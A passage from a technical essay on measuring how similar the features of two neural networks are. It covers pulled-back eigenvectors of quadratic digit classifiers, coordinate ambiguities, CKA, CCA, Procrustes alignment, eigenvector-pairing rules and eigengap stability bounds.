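The cosine similarity is 0.97 between the first pulled-back eigenvectors and 0.80 between the second ones. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the networks had learned slightly different features, although they compute the same function. The stretched network's two pulled-back eigenvectors have a cosine similarity of 0.38 with each other, so they are about 67 degrees apart.

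The effective number of eigenvalues, as Pearce and colleagues define it, also changes, from 1.6 for the plain network to 1.3 for the stretched one. With only the top eigenvector kept, the plain network still gives the correct score of 6 for the image $(1,1)$, but the stretched network gives 5.1. The numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of $Q_k$ are safer to compare because, by Sylvester's law of inertia, no choice of $G$ changes them.

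A different stretch can reverse the ranking of the eigenvectors. Let the hidden coordinates be $h_1 = 2(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $h_2 = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. The same score is then $\tfrac34h_1^2 + h_2^2$, so the larger eigenvalue belongs to $h_2$ and the top pulled-back eigenvector is $(1,-1)$. Its similarity to the plain network's top eigenvector is 0. Comparing vectors of the same rank would give 0 for both pairs, while matching each vector to its most similar counterpart would give 1. Ranking by $|\lambda_i|$ times the squared length of $p_i$ restores the correct order here because these $p_i$ are perpendicular. When they aren't, reranking can't correct their directions.

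Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made the same kind of change to trained networks. In a small, standard digit classifier, he multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The average change was 0.05 in a network for small colour photographs. Cain compared hidden vectors of images, not eigenvectors, and inserted the matrices by hand. His experiment therefore shows that the ambiguity exists in real networks, but not how much two ordinary training runs differ because of it.

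### How far training fixes the hidden coordinates

Whether training rules out most choices of $G$ may depend on how it penalizes large weights. The closest published analysis, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), compares two penalties in linear recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. If the penalty applies to the product of the two weight matrices, stretching any coordinate of the user vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the item vectors by the same factor leaves the training loss unchanged, so cosine similarities between items are arbitrary. With as many coordinates as items, one such rescaling makes every item vector perpendicular to every other.

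If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is fixed up to a rotation, so cosine similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the product penalty, three reasonable rescalings of the same solution gave very different similarities between items.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles unconstrained, not from cosine similarity itself. Steck and colleagues had already given much the same explanation, so the disagreement is mostly about how strongly to warn people. Either way, one has to check what the training objective constrains.

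For the digit classifier the answer is fairly encouraging. Weight decay acts on $E$, $W$ and $V$ separately. If it amounted to a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the relevant part of the penalty after a change $G$ would be

$$\mathrm{tr}(P\,EE^T) + \mathrm{tr}\big(P^{-1}(W^TW + V^TV)\big), \qquad P = G^TG,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This depends on $G$ only through $P$, so rotations are free. For widths up to 784 it normally has a single minimum, and a network already at that minimum satisfies

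$$EE^T = W^TW + V^TV.$$

The penalty thus selects one set of hidden coordinates up to rotation, and rotations do not affect the pull-back. This argument is by analogy with Steck and colleagues' result. It holds only approximately for the real classifiers, because Pearce and colleagues trained them with AdamW, whose weight decay is not exactly a penalty on squared weights, and because training may stop before the balance is reached.

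Noise can also affect the choice of $G$, depending on where it enters. In the workshop experiment, noise also reached the hidden vector. Noise of equal strength in all hidden directions does more damage in some coordinate systems than in others, so it favours particular choices of $G$. The conference experiment added noise only to the images, which leaves $G$ completely free. Steck and colleagues draw the same contrast. Corrupting the inputs of their linear model is equivalent to the penalty on the product, which doesn't fix the scaling.

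So two runs of the same width probably end up with comparable hidden coordinates, which is consistent with the high similarities that Pearce and colleagues found at equal widths. But the balance equation doesn't make $EE^T$ a multiple of the identity, so pulled-back eigenvectors can be reproducible and still differ from the eigenvectors of $M_k$. Networks of different widths also satisfy the equation with different matrices, so some of the drop in similarity at width 30 could come from the coordinates. Recomputing the scores from $M_k$ would show how much, using only the trained weights.

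The eigenvectors of $M_k$ also depend on coordinates, in this case the pixels. They would change if we measured the brightness of some pixels in different units. The advantage of pixel space is that every classifier receives the same pixels in the same units, so any distortion from the units is the same for both networks.

### Adding the same quadratic form to every digit

$M_k$ depends only on the scores, but the scores contain something that the classifier's answers do not. To turn ten scores $s_0, \dots, s_9$ into probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function,

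$$\text{probability of digit } k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to all ten scores doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of each probability by the same factor. The number can differ from image to image, so it can be $x^TCx$ for any symmetric matrix $C$. Adding it turns every $M_k$ into $M_k + C$.

Adding $C$ does change the eigenvectors. If one digit has the matrix $M$ from the example above and $C = \mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, the top eigenvector moves from $(1,1)$ to about $(1, 0.30)$, a cosine similarity of 0.88. The probabilities constrain only the differences between the digits' matrices, so for any single digit one can choose $C$ to make $M_k + C$ equal any symmetric matrix.

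Subtracting the average over digits removes the ambiguity:

$$M_k^{\mathrm{c}} = M_k - \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9} M_j.$$

If every $M_j$ contains the same $C$, their average also contains $C$, so subtracting the average cancels it. One can also subtract the average of the ten rows of head weights from each row before computing anything else, which has the same effect on $Q_k$ and $M_k$.

It is hard to say whether centering changes much in trained classifiers. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the derivatives with respect to the ten scores always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row of the head at its random starting value, apart from any shrinkage due to weight decay. AdamW rescales the update for each weight separately, so the updates no longer cancel exactly. Each run could therefore end with its own quadratic form that is shared by all ten scores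 and doesn't help tell digits apart. I expect it to be small after training with strong weight decay, but I can't check this from the published similarities.

Pearce and colleagues describe no centering for the ten digits, but they subtract outputs in other cases. For the classifier with two answers, "True" and "False", they decomposed the difference between the two outputs, because only that difference affects the probabilities. In a small language model, they subtracted the average output for nine other verbs from the output for "swim", which helped remove grammatical patterns common to all verbs. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page that introduces the method, also compares two outputs by subtracting their interaction matrices.

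Centering changes what the eigenvectors describe. The centered matrix for the digit 3 contains minus one tenth of the matrix for 8, so its eigenvectors show what distinguishes a 3 from the average digit, and strokes that all digits share cancel out. This is probably what one wants when comparing networks.

### Blank pixels and weighting by the images

Some pixels near the corners are blank in every training image. If pixel $j$ is always zero, every entry in row $j$ and column $j$ of $M_k$ is multiplied by zero, so the training images don't determine those entries. Two networks could therefore give the same scores to every training image and still have different eigenvectors.

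Without noise in training, the embedding weights for such a pixel get no gradient, so they keep their random starting values except that weight decay shrinks them. With the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the conference experiment, about three quarters of the starting value would remain after 20 epochs (passes through the training images), and about one quarter after 100. These leftover random weights lower the similarity between runs. If they make up a fraction $f$ of the squared length of each of two vectors that otherwise match perfectly, the cosine similarity is about $1-f$.

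Pixels that are rarely active cause a different problem, the overfitting described earlier. Pearce and colleagues constructed a pattern confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than one percent of images. Adding this pattern to other images made a classifier trained without noise misclassify them. So the weights on those pixels did affect the classifier's output, though this is rarely visible with ordinary test images.

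One remedy is to weight pixels by how they vary in the data. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^T$ over the images. (This is the covariance matrix without subtraction of the mean, which suits a classifier that works on raw pixels.) The weighted cosine similarity of two pixel-space features $p$ and $p'$ is

$$\frac{p^T\Sigma p'}{\sqrt{p^T\Sigma p}\,\sqrt{p'^T\Sigma p'}}.$$

Since $p^T\Sigma p'$ is the average of $(p\cdot x)(p'\cdot x)$, the weighted similarity measures how similar the two features' responses are across images. Blank pixels contribute nothing. In the earlier example of two pixels that always have equal brightness, the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have an ordinary similarity of 0 and a weighted similarity of 1.

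Decomposing $\Sigma^{1/2}M_k\Sigma^{1/2}$ instead of $M_k$ gives eigenvectors that fit this measure. The decomposition again depends on $M_k$ and the images but not on the hidden coordinates. Cain proposes a closely related method, which fixes the hidden coordinates by whitening, a linear change that makes the average of $hh^T$ the identity. Whitening the hidden vectors and then pulling back the eigenvectors gives exactly the weighted decomposition of $M_k$. Perpendicular rows of equal length in $E$ correspond to the ordinary inner product between images, and whitened hidden vectors correspond to the inner product weighted by $\Sigma$. Choosing hidden coordinates therefore amounts to choosing how to measure angles in pixel space. These equivalences are also derivations.

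The case for weighting by second moments is exact only under an assumption. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that the average product of two networks' outputs depends, for quadratic functions, on fourth moments of the inputs (averages of products of four pixels). They work this out for independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1. The same calculation for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ gives, for two input-space matrices $A$ and $B$,

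$$2\,\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma B\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma)\,\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma),$$

in which $\Sigma$ is all that matters about the data. Digit images are far from Gaussian, so for them the weighting is an approximation.

In the same paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested a similarity score computed from network weights without any weighting. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, under nine input distributions, and checked whether the score tracked the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always $-10$. They attribute the drop to weights that had almost no influence on the result, the same problem that blank pixels cause.

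However, weighting makes the comparison depend on a dataset, and avoiding that dependence was what made weight-based features attractive. It also hides behaviour on unusual inputs, such as the response to Pearce and colleagues' edge pattern. It can also overstate agreement. Brightness is never negative, so the average digit dominates $\Sigma$, and two features that both overlap with the average digit will get a high weighted similarity even if their details differ. Subtracting the mean image reduces this effect, but the result no longer corresponds to the responses that enter the score.

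Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel during training changes the average of $xx^T$ from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma + \sigma^2I$, so no pixel is blank and the network learns to ignore the corners. In the conference experiment, noise supplied roughly $0.5^2/(0.5^2+0.3^2)$, or three quarters, of the total squared brightness during training. Weighting by $\Sigma + \sigma^2I$ would match the inputs that experiment's classifiers learned from, and it is a compromise between the ordinary inner product and the one weighted by clean images.

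## Comparing hidden layers through their responses to the same examples

Pull-back relies on the digit classifier's linear embedding and quadratic scores, which most networks lack. After a few ReLU layers, no single matrix plays the role of $E^T$ in mapping a hidden direction back to the pixels. But we can still run both networks on the same $N$ examples and record each hidden direction's response to every example. This gives a vector of $N$ entries for each direction, whatever the network's width, so directions from the two networks can be compared.

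In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) define a neuron as the vector of its responses to a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. The definition extends to any direction in the hidden space. For features that can be written in pixels, the cosine similarity between two response vectors is the $\Sigma$-weighted similarity from the previous section.

### Gram matrices and their eigenvectors

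Let $H$ be the $N$-by-$d$ matrix whose rows are a network's hidden vectors for the $N$ examples, after subtracting each column's average. The network's Gram matrix is

$$K = HH^T.$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the Gram matrix $HH^T$ is the inner product of the hidden layer's responses to examples $a$ and $b$. Given the same $N$ examples, a 30-wide and a 300-wide network both have $N$-by-$N$ Gram matrices, with rows and columns in the same order. The Gram matrix also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of hidden axes, because rotating the hidden space turns $H$ into $HR^T$, and $HR^TRH^T = HH^T$.

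$K$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$, each with $N$ entries. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. Each $u_i$ with a nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to one of the layer's principal components, a direction $c_i$ in the hidden space with $Hc_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,u_i$. The entries of $u_i$ are therefore the examples' activations along $c_i$, up to scale, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of the hidden vectors along $c_i$.

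The Gram matrix $K$ and the matrix $Q_k$ have different eigenvectors. An eigenvalue of $Q_k$ measures how strongly a direction affects the score for one digit, whereas an eigenvalue of $K$ measures how much the hidden vector varies along a direction, whether or not later layers use it. In the digit classifier, $K$ depends only on the images and the embedding, so two classifiers with the same embedding would have identical Gram matrices even if their interaction matrices were completely different.

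### CKA, CCA and one shared direction

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of $N^2$ numbers. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially a measure of the angle between them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and wrote it in terms of eigenvectors:

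$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

The primes mark the second network. The score lies between 0 and 1, and computing it doesn't require eigenvectors, because the numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $H^TH'$. For widths 30 and 300, that matrix has 9,000 entries, while a Gram matrix for MNIST's 10,000 test images has 100 million.

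Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older method. It looks for one direction in each network such that the two response vectors correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $d$ is the smaller width and $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_d$ are the resulting correlations, the mean squared canonical correlation is

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2 = \frac1d\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2,$$

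where the second sum covers eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. (This assumes that each network's neurons have linearly independent responses.) It is the numerator of CKA without the eigenvalue weights.

A small example shows what the weights do. Take four images: a thick slanted 3, a thin upright 3, a thick upright 8 and a thin slanted 8. Three perpendicular response vectors then separate them by digit, by thickness and by slant:

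$$u_{\text{digit}} = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad u_{\text{thick}} = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad u_{\text{slant}} = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Suppose both networks have Gram eigenvalues 9 and 1. In the first case, both respond most strongly to the digit, but the weaker direction is thickness in one network and slant in the other. Only the top eigenvectors agree, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9\cdot 9}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{82}} = \frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99.$$

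In the second case, one network responds strongly to thickness and the other to slant, and both respond weakly to the digit. Only the second eigenvectors agree, so CKA is $1/82$, or about 0.01. Mean squared CCA is $1/2$ in both cases.

The two networks here have a CKA of 0.99 even though they share only one direction out of two. The other direction may still matter, because although its responses are a third as large as those of the top one, the next layer can compensate with weights three times as large. CCA has the opposite weakness, since its score would be the same if the networks shared only the weaker direction.

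Real networks can come close to the first case. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found layers in large image networks where one component explained most of the variance. As the first components of two layers come to explain all the variance, CKA approaches $(u_1\cdot u'_1)^2$. A simple check is to remove the first component from each layer and compute CKA again. For a finer check, Kornblith and colleagues suggest multiplying each eigenvector of one Gram matrix by the other Gram matrix and measuring how much its direction and length change. In the first case, multiplying $u_{\text{digit}}$ by the other network's matrix gives $9u_{\text{digit}}$, as in its own network, while multiplying $u_{\text{thick}}$ gives zero.

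### Why CCA fails for wide layers

One apparent advantage of CCA is that multiplying either network's hidden vectors by any invertible matrix $G$ leaves its score unchanged. In the previous section, this kind of multiplication changed the pulled-back eigenvectors. The plain and stretched two-pixel networks there compute the same function, and their CCA score is 1, as it should be. Their CKA score is only $5/\sqrt{34}$, or about 0.86, if the two pixels vary independently and by the same amount. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure with CCA's invariance so that they could compare layers and architectures that have no natural alignment.

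Kornblith and colleagues object that the choice among these coordinate systems affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, and separately trained networks tend to have similar large principal components, so a measure that discards variance misses something the networks have in common. The balance condition for weight decay in the previous section also supports this objection, because it allows rotations but not stretches.

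Kornblith and colleagues also prove that any score unaffected by invertible matrices must treat two sufficiently wide layers as the same, whatever the networks have learned, if each layer's response vectors span the whole $N$-dimensional space. Suppose each layer has as many neurons as there are examples, and its response vectors are linearly independent. Then $H$ and $H'$ are both invertible (leaving centering aside), and $A = H^{-1}H'$ is an invertible matrix with $HA = H'$. The proof extends to layers wider than $N$. Centering reduces the space to $N-1$ dimensions, so $N-1$ neurons with linearly independent responses are enough for a perfect CCA score.

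More examples usually cure this, but not in the digit classifier. Its hidden vectors are linear functions of 784 pixels. If a 1,000-wide embedding has full rank, its neurons' response vectors span everything that any linear function of the pixels can produce, on any number of images. The response space of a 30-wide classifier lies entirely inside that one, so all 30 canonical correlations are 1. CCA would report perfect agreement between this hidden layer and that of every other classifier, trained or not. (This follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

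Raghu and colleagues designed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to avoid such empty matches by first discarding directions with little variance. They argue that many of these directions are mostly noise. SVCCA keeps enough principal components to explain most of the variance in each layer, typically 99 percent, then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations. In a toy regression task, the most active neurons of two networks looked quite different, but the top SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign.

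The result can depend heavily on the cutoff. In the four-image example, the top direction explains 90 percent of the variance. A cutoff of 99 percent keeps both directions and gives a score of 0.5 in both cases, while a cutoff of 90 percent keeps only the top direction and gives scores of 1 and 0.

### Rotating one network onto another

A third approach is to line up the hidden spaces themselves. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that makes $HR$ as close as possible to $H'$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $H^TH' = ASB^T$, where $S$ is diagonal and $A$ and $B$ have perpendicular columns of length 1: the best choice is $R = AB^T$. The remaining squared distance is

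$$\|H\|^2 + \|H'\|^2 - 2\,\|H^TH'\|_*,$$

where $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$ and $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the diagonal entries of $S$). Dividing the nuclear norm by $\|H\|\,\|H'\|$ gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

The nuclear-norm formula for the alignment doesn't require equal widths, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. For widths 30 and 300, $H^TH'$ is a 30-by-300 matrix, which has singular values like any other. This amounts to appending 270 zero columns to the narrower network's matrix $H$ before rotating, which makes sense here because the rotation can place the 30 original dimensions anywhere in the 300-dimensional space. The matrix $R$ also maps individual features from the narrow network to the wide one. A 30-entry eigenvector $v$ becomes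 $R^Tv$, which has 300 entries and can be compared with the wide network's eigenvectors.

Another option is to reduce both layers to the same number of principal components before comparing them, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) does for populations of neurons. The comparison then misses anything the wide network represents only in the discarded components.

Fitting a rotation can also create agreement. Any set of perpendicular unit vectors can be rotated onto any other set of the same size, so a rotation fitted to the two networks' top eigenvectors would always make them match perfectly. One has to fit the rotation to the responses instead, then compare the eigenvectors. Even so, a rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 adjustable numbers, and with few examples some of the fit will be accidental. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence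 in Neural Systems* (2025) uses cross-validation to address this, fitting the rotation on four fifths of the examples and scoring it on the rest.

The choice of axes doesn't matter in the digit classifier. But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input generally changes what the network computes. Procrustes alignment and CKA both ignore rotations, so they give a perfect score when comparing a layer that has one neuron per stroke with a rotated copy that spreads every stroke over all its neurons.

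Klabunde and colleagues warn against using such measures on a classifier's predictions, because reordering the entries doesn't affect the score. A classifier that called every 3 an 8 and every 8 a 3 would count as identical to a correct one.

### Choosing among the measures

The table adds a third case to the four-image example. In this case, both networks respond to digit and thickness but rank them in opposite order. The table also includes linear regression, scored as the share of variance in the first network's responses that a linear function of the second network's responses can explain.

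| Measure | Changes that do not affect the score | Only the top directions agree | Only the second directions agree | Same two directions, opposite ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent | rotation, uniform scaling; other invertible maps only if the same subspace is kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | rotation, uniform scaling; any invertible map of the second network | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
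| Procrustes similarity | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

CKA and Procrustes similarity are unaffected by the same changes, yet they give 0.22 and 0.60 in the last column. CKA weights each match by the product of two variances, and Procrustes similarity in these cases by the product of two standard deviations, so CKA depends more on the largest components. Knowing which changes don't affect a measure is therefore not enough to predict its score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly concludes that a rise in one similarity score doesn't imply that every aspect of two networks' geometry is converging.

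For comparing top features across widths, CKA or Procrustes similarity seems the better starting point, since both account for how strong each direction is. Either score should be read alongside the individual values of $(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2$, which show which directions agree, and the two lists of eigenvalues, which show how much each direction contributes to the total. Raw scores at different widths also need correcting. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated layers score higher as width grows relative to the number of examples.

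Similarity measures are difficult to test because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures, addresses this by using networks trained to differ in controlled ways. In one of its six tests, artificial marks in the training data reveal the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. Networks trained with equally reliable marks should rely on them to a similar degree, so a good measure should score these networks as more similar to each other than to the rest. This is close to testing whether two networks use the same features. The other five tests concern differences in accuracy, individual predictions, randomized labels, altered training examples and the distance between layers. None of them is designed to check whether a measure can recognize the same features in a narrow network and a wide one.

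## Pairing eigenvectors and handling nearly equal eigenvalues

Once the features of two networks have the same number of entries, their absolute cosine similarities form a table $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ compares feature $i$ of the first network with feature $j$ of the second. Averaging some of these entries gives a single score, but the two digit-classifier papers used different rules for choosing which ones to average. The choice of rule matters most when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because the ranking of the eigenvectors, and even the eigenvectors themselves, can then change between runs that compute almost the same function.

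### Pairing by rank, by best match and one to one

For the top $k$ features of each network, the three usual scores are

$$\underbrace{\frac1k\sum_i C_{ii}}_{\text{same rank}},\qquad \underbrace{\frac1k\sum_i \max_j C_{ij}}_{\text{best match}},\qquad \underbrace{\max_\pi\,\frac1k\sum_i C_{i\,\pi(i)}}_{\text{one-to-one}},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of giving each feature of the first network its own partner in the second. Ten features already allow 3.6 million such assignments, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

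Suppose two networks learn the same two perpendicular strokes but rank them in opposite order. The table is then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Pairing by rank gives 0, while best match and one-to-one assignment both give 1. The 0 may be correct, because pairing by rank tests the order of the features as well as their content. But we can't tell from a low score whether the order or the content differs.

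Best match has a different problem, which is that it can pair several features with the same one. Suppose the first network has features $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second has $b_1 = 0.8\,a_1 + 0.6\,a_2$ and $b_2$, which is perpendicular to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. Best match pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ and leaves $b_2$ without a partner.

| Rule | Same features, swapped order | Two features choose $b_1$ |
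|---|---|---|
| Same rank | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best match, starting from the first network | 1 | 0.70 |
| Best match, starting from the second network | 1 | 0.40 |
| One-to-one | 1 | 0.40 |

Best match never scores lower than one-to-one assignment, because it maximizes the same sum with fewer restrictions. Li and colleagues found that the two rules gave the same partners for most neurons in their image networks, especially the highly correlated ones. Where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks sometimes use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace, such as six filters for faces in one network and five in the other. One-to-one assignment then leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, while best match gives it a partner that another filter already has.

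Perpendicular features limit this sharing, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. A vector can therefore have a similarity above 0.71 with only one of them, but it can have a similarity of 0.5 with four. So in the workshop experiment, the best matches of about 0.9 between 300-wide classifiers must nearly all have had partners of their own. At 0.5 to 0.6, two to four features of the wide classifier could have shared one partner in the 30-wide classifier. (Pulled-back eigenvectors aren't exactly perpendicular, so these limits are approximate.)

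### Pairing lists of different lengths

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show that best match also favours wide networks. In their example, networks X and Y have three units each and no units in common, while Z has six units that cover both sets. The best-match score is 1 from either X or Y to Z, but 0 from X to Y. One-to-one assignment gives the same scores if it leaves the extra units of Z without partners.

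They propose soft matching instead. Each of the $N$ units in one network distributes a total weight of $1/N$ among the units in the other, and each of those $N'$ units receives a total weight of $1/N'$. The score is the highest average correlation that such a distribution allows. It is the same in both directions and is 0.5 between X and Z.

Soft matching can be too strict for comparing top features. If 30 of a wide classifier's 300 features exactly match the 30 features of a narrow one, and the other 270 are perpendicular to them, each exact match can carry only 1/300 of the total matching weight, so the score is 0.1. The score is the same even if those 270 features have eigenvalues close to zero. Using only the top $k$ features of each network avoids this, and soft matching then reduces to one-to-one assignment.

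A stricter form of best match keeps a pair only if each member is the other's best match. In the example above, this rule would keep $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leave $a_2$ unpaired. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use it in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* to find shared neurons in large language and vision models. When they applied the same procedure to untrained networks, they found few pairs and no trend with size, so the rule alone doesn't produce the pattern they report for trained networks. Because the rule discards features without a mutual best match, the share of features that are paired matters as much as how similar the pairs are.

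Searching for well-matched pairs of vectors also picks up chance similarities, whose size depends on network width. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reduces the effect of these similarities for response vectors by choosing pairs on one set of examples and measuring their correlations on another. Eigenvectors computed from weights have no examples to split, so the similarity expected by chance must be estimated separately.

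### Positive and negative eigenvalues

Cosine similarity ignores the sign of an eigenvalue, so it can't tell whether a pattern counts for a digit or against it. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular patterns of length 1, and let two networks have the input-space matrices

$$M = 3\,pp^T - 2\,qq^T, \qquad M' = -3\,pp^T + 2\,qq^T.$$

Since $M' = -M$, every image that raises the score in one network lowers it by the same amount in the other. Yet all three rules give a perfect 1, because both networks have the same eigenvectors in the same order of $|\lambda|$. If we pair eigenvectors only when their eigenvalues have the same sign, we compare $p$ with $q$ and get 0.

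Listing positive and negative eigenvalues separately can also prevent a score that is too low. Suppose patterns $p$ and $q$ have eigenvalues 5 and $-4.9$ in one network, and 4.9 and $-5$ in the other. The two networks compute almost identical functions, but a joint ranking by $|\lambda|$ puts $p$ first in one network and $q$ first in the other, so pairing by rank gives a score of 0.

Comparing only positive eigenvectors, as in the workshop experiment, avoids the sign problem but can miss a real difference. For the digit 1, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and they expect it to cancel the response to 4s. Two networks could share that positive eigenvector and still respond differently to 4s if only one of them learned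 the negative one. Their conference paper describes a similar case for the digit 4, where the first negative eigenvector marks a region that, if filled in, would most likely turn the image into a 9.

### Weighting the pairs

A plain average counts every pair of eigenvectors equally. Suppose both networks have positive eigenvalues 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the first pair has a similarity of 0.95 while the other four have 0.4. The plain average is 0.51. Weighting each pair by its eigenvalue raises the score to 0.71, and weighting by the square of the eigenvalue raises it to 0.87. The same comparison could therefore look like weak or strong agreement, depending on the weights. Reporting the similarities rank by rank, next to the eigenvalues, avoids having to choose weights.

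We can also skip pairing and take the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. CKA compares Gram matrices this way, but here the eigenvalues, and therefore the score, can be negative. The two opposite networks above score $-1$. If two networks share two features but rank them in opposite order, the score depends on how different the features' strengths are. With eigenvalues 5 and 4 in one network and 4 and 5 in the other, the score is 0.98. With 9 and 1 in one and 1 and 9 in the other, it is 0.22, which is reasonable because those networks do respond differently.

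### How close eigenvalues destabilize eigenvectors

Consider a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and $1-g$, where $g$ is the eigengap, and add a small interaction $\varepsilon$ between its two eigenvectors:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & 1-g\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without $\varepsilon$, the top eigenvector is $(1,0)$. With it, the top eigenvector is $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for some angle $\theta$, and the other one is $w = (-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$. Since $Mv$ must be a multiple of $v$, it is perpendicular to $w$:

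$$0 = w^TMv = \varepsilon\cos2\theta - \tfrac{g}{2}\sin2\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tan2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{g}.$$

The same change to the matrix, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, turns the eigenvector much further when the gap is small. If the gap is 0.5, then $\tan2\theta = 0.2$, the eigenvector turns by 5.7 degrees, and its cosine similarity with $(1,0)$ is 0.995. If the gap is 0.02, then $\tan2\theta = 5$, the eigenvector turns by 39 degrees, and the similarity is about 0.77.

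Two training runs can differ by more than this, because each can depart from the common pattern differently. Suppose one run has $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the other has $\varepsilon = -0.05$, again with a gap of 0.02. Their top eigenvectors turn in opposite directions and are 79 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.20, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.995. A researcher who looked only at the top eigenvectors would conclude that the networks had learned different features, although they compute nearly the same function.

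The general statement is a theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970. Its usual form involves a gap between eigenvalues of the two different matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs a gap in only one of them. Sort the eigenvalues of $M$ from largest to smallest, keeping their signs, and let $\theta_j$ be the angle between the $j$-th eigenvectors of $M$ and $M'$. Then

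$$\sin\theta_j \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|M'-M\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\;\lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. The first and last eigenvalues each have only one neighbour, so only one gap applies to their eigenvectors.

For the two-by-two example with a gap of 0.5, the bound on $\sin\theta$ is 0.2 and the true value is 0.098. With a gap of 0.02, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. Yu and colleagues show that the factor 2 in the bound can't be improved. In the simplest case of their example, $M$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and $M'$ is diagonal with entries $2-\epsilon$ and 2, for a tiny $\epsilon>0$. The operator norm of $M-M'$ is just over half the gap between $M$'s eigenvalues, and the top eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the bound is just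 above the true value of 1.

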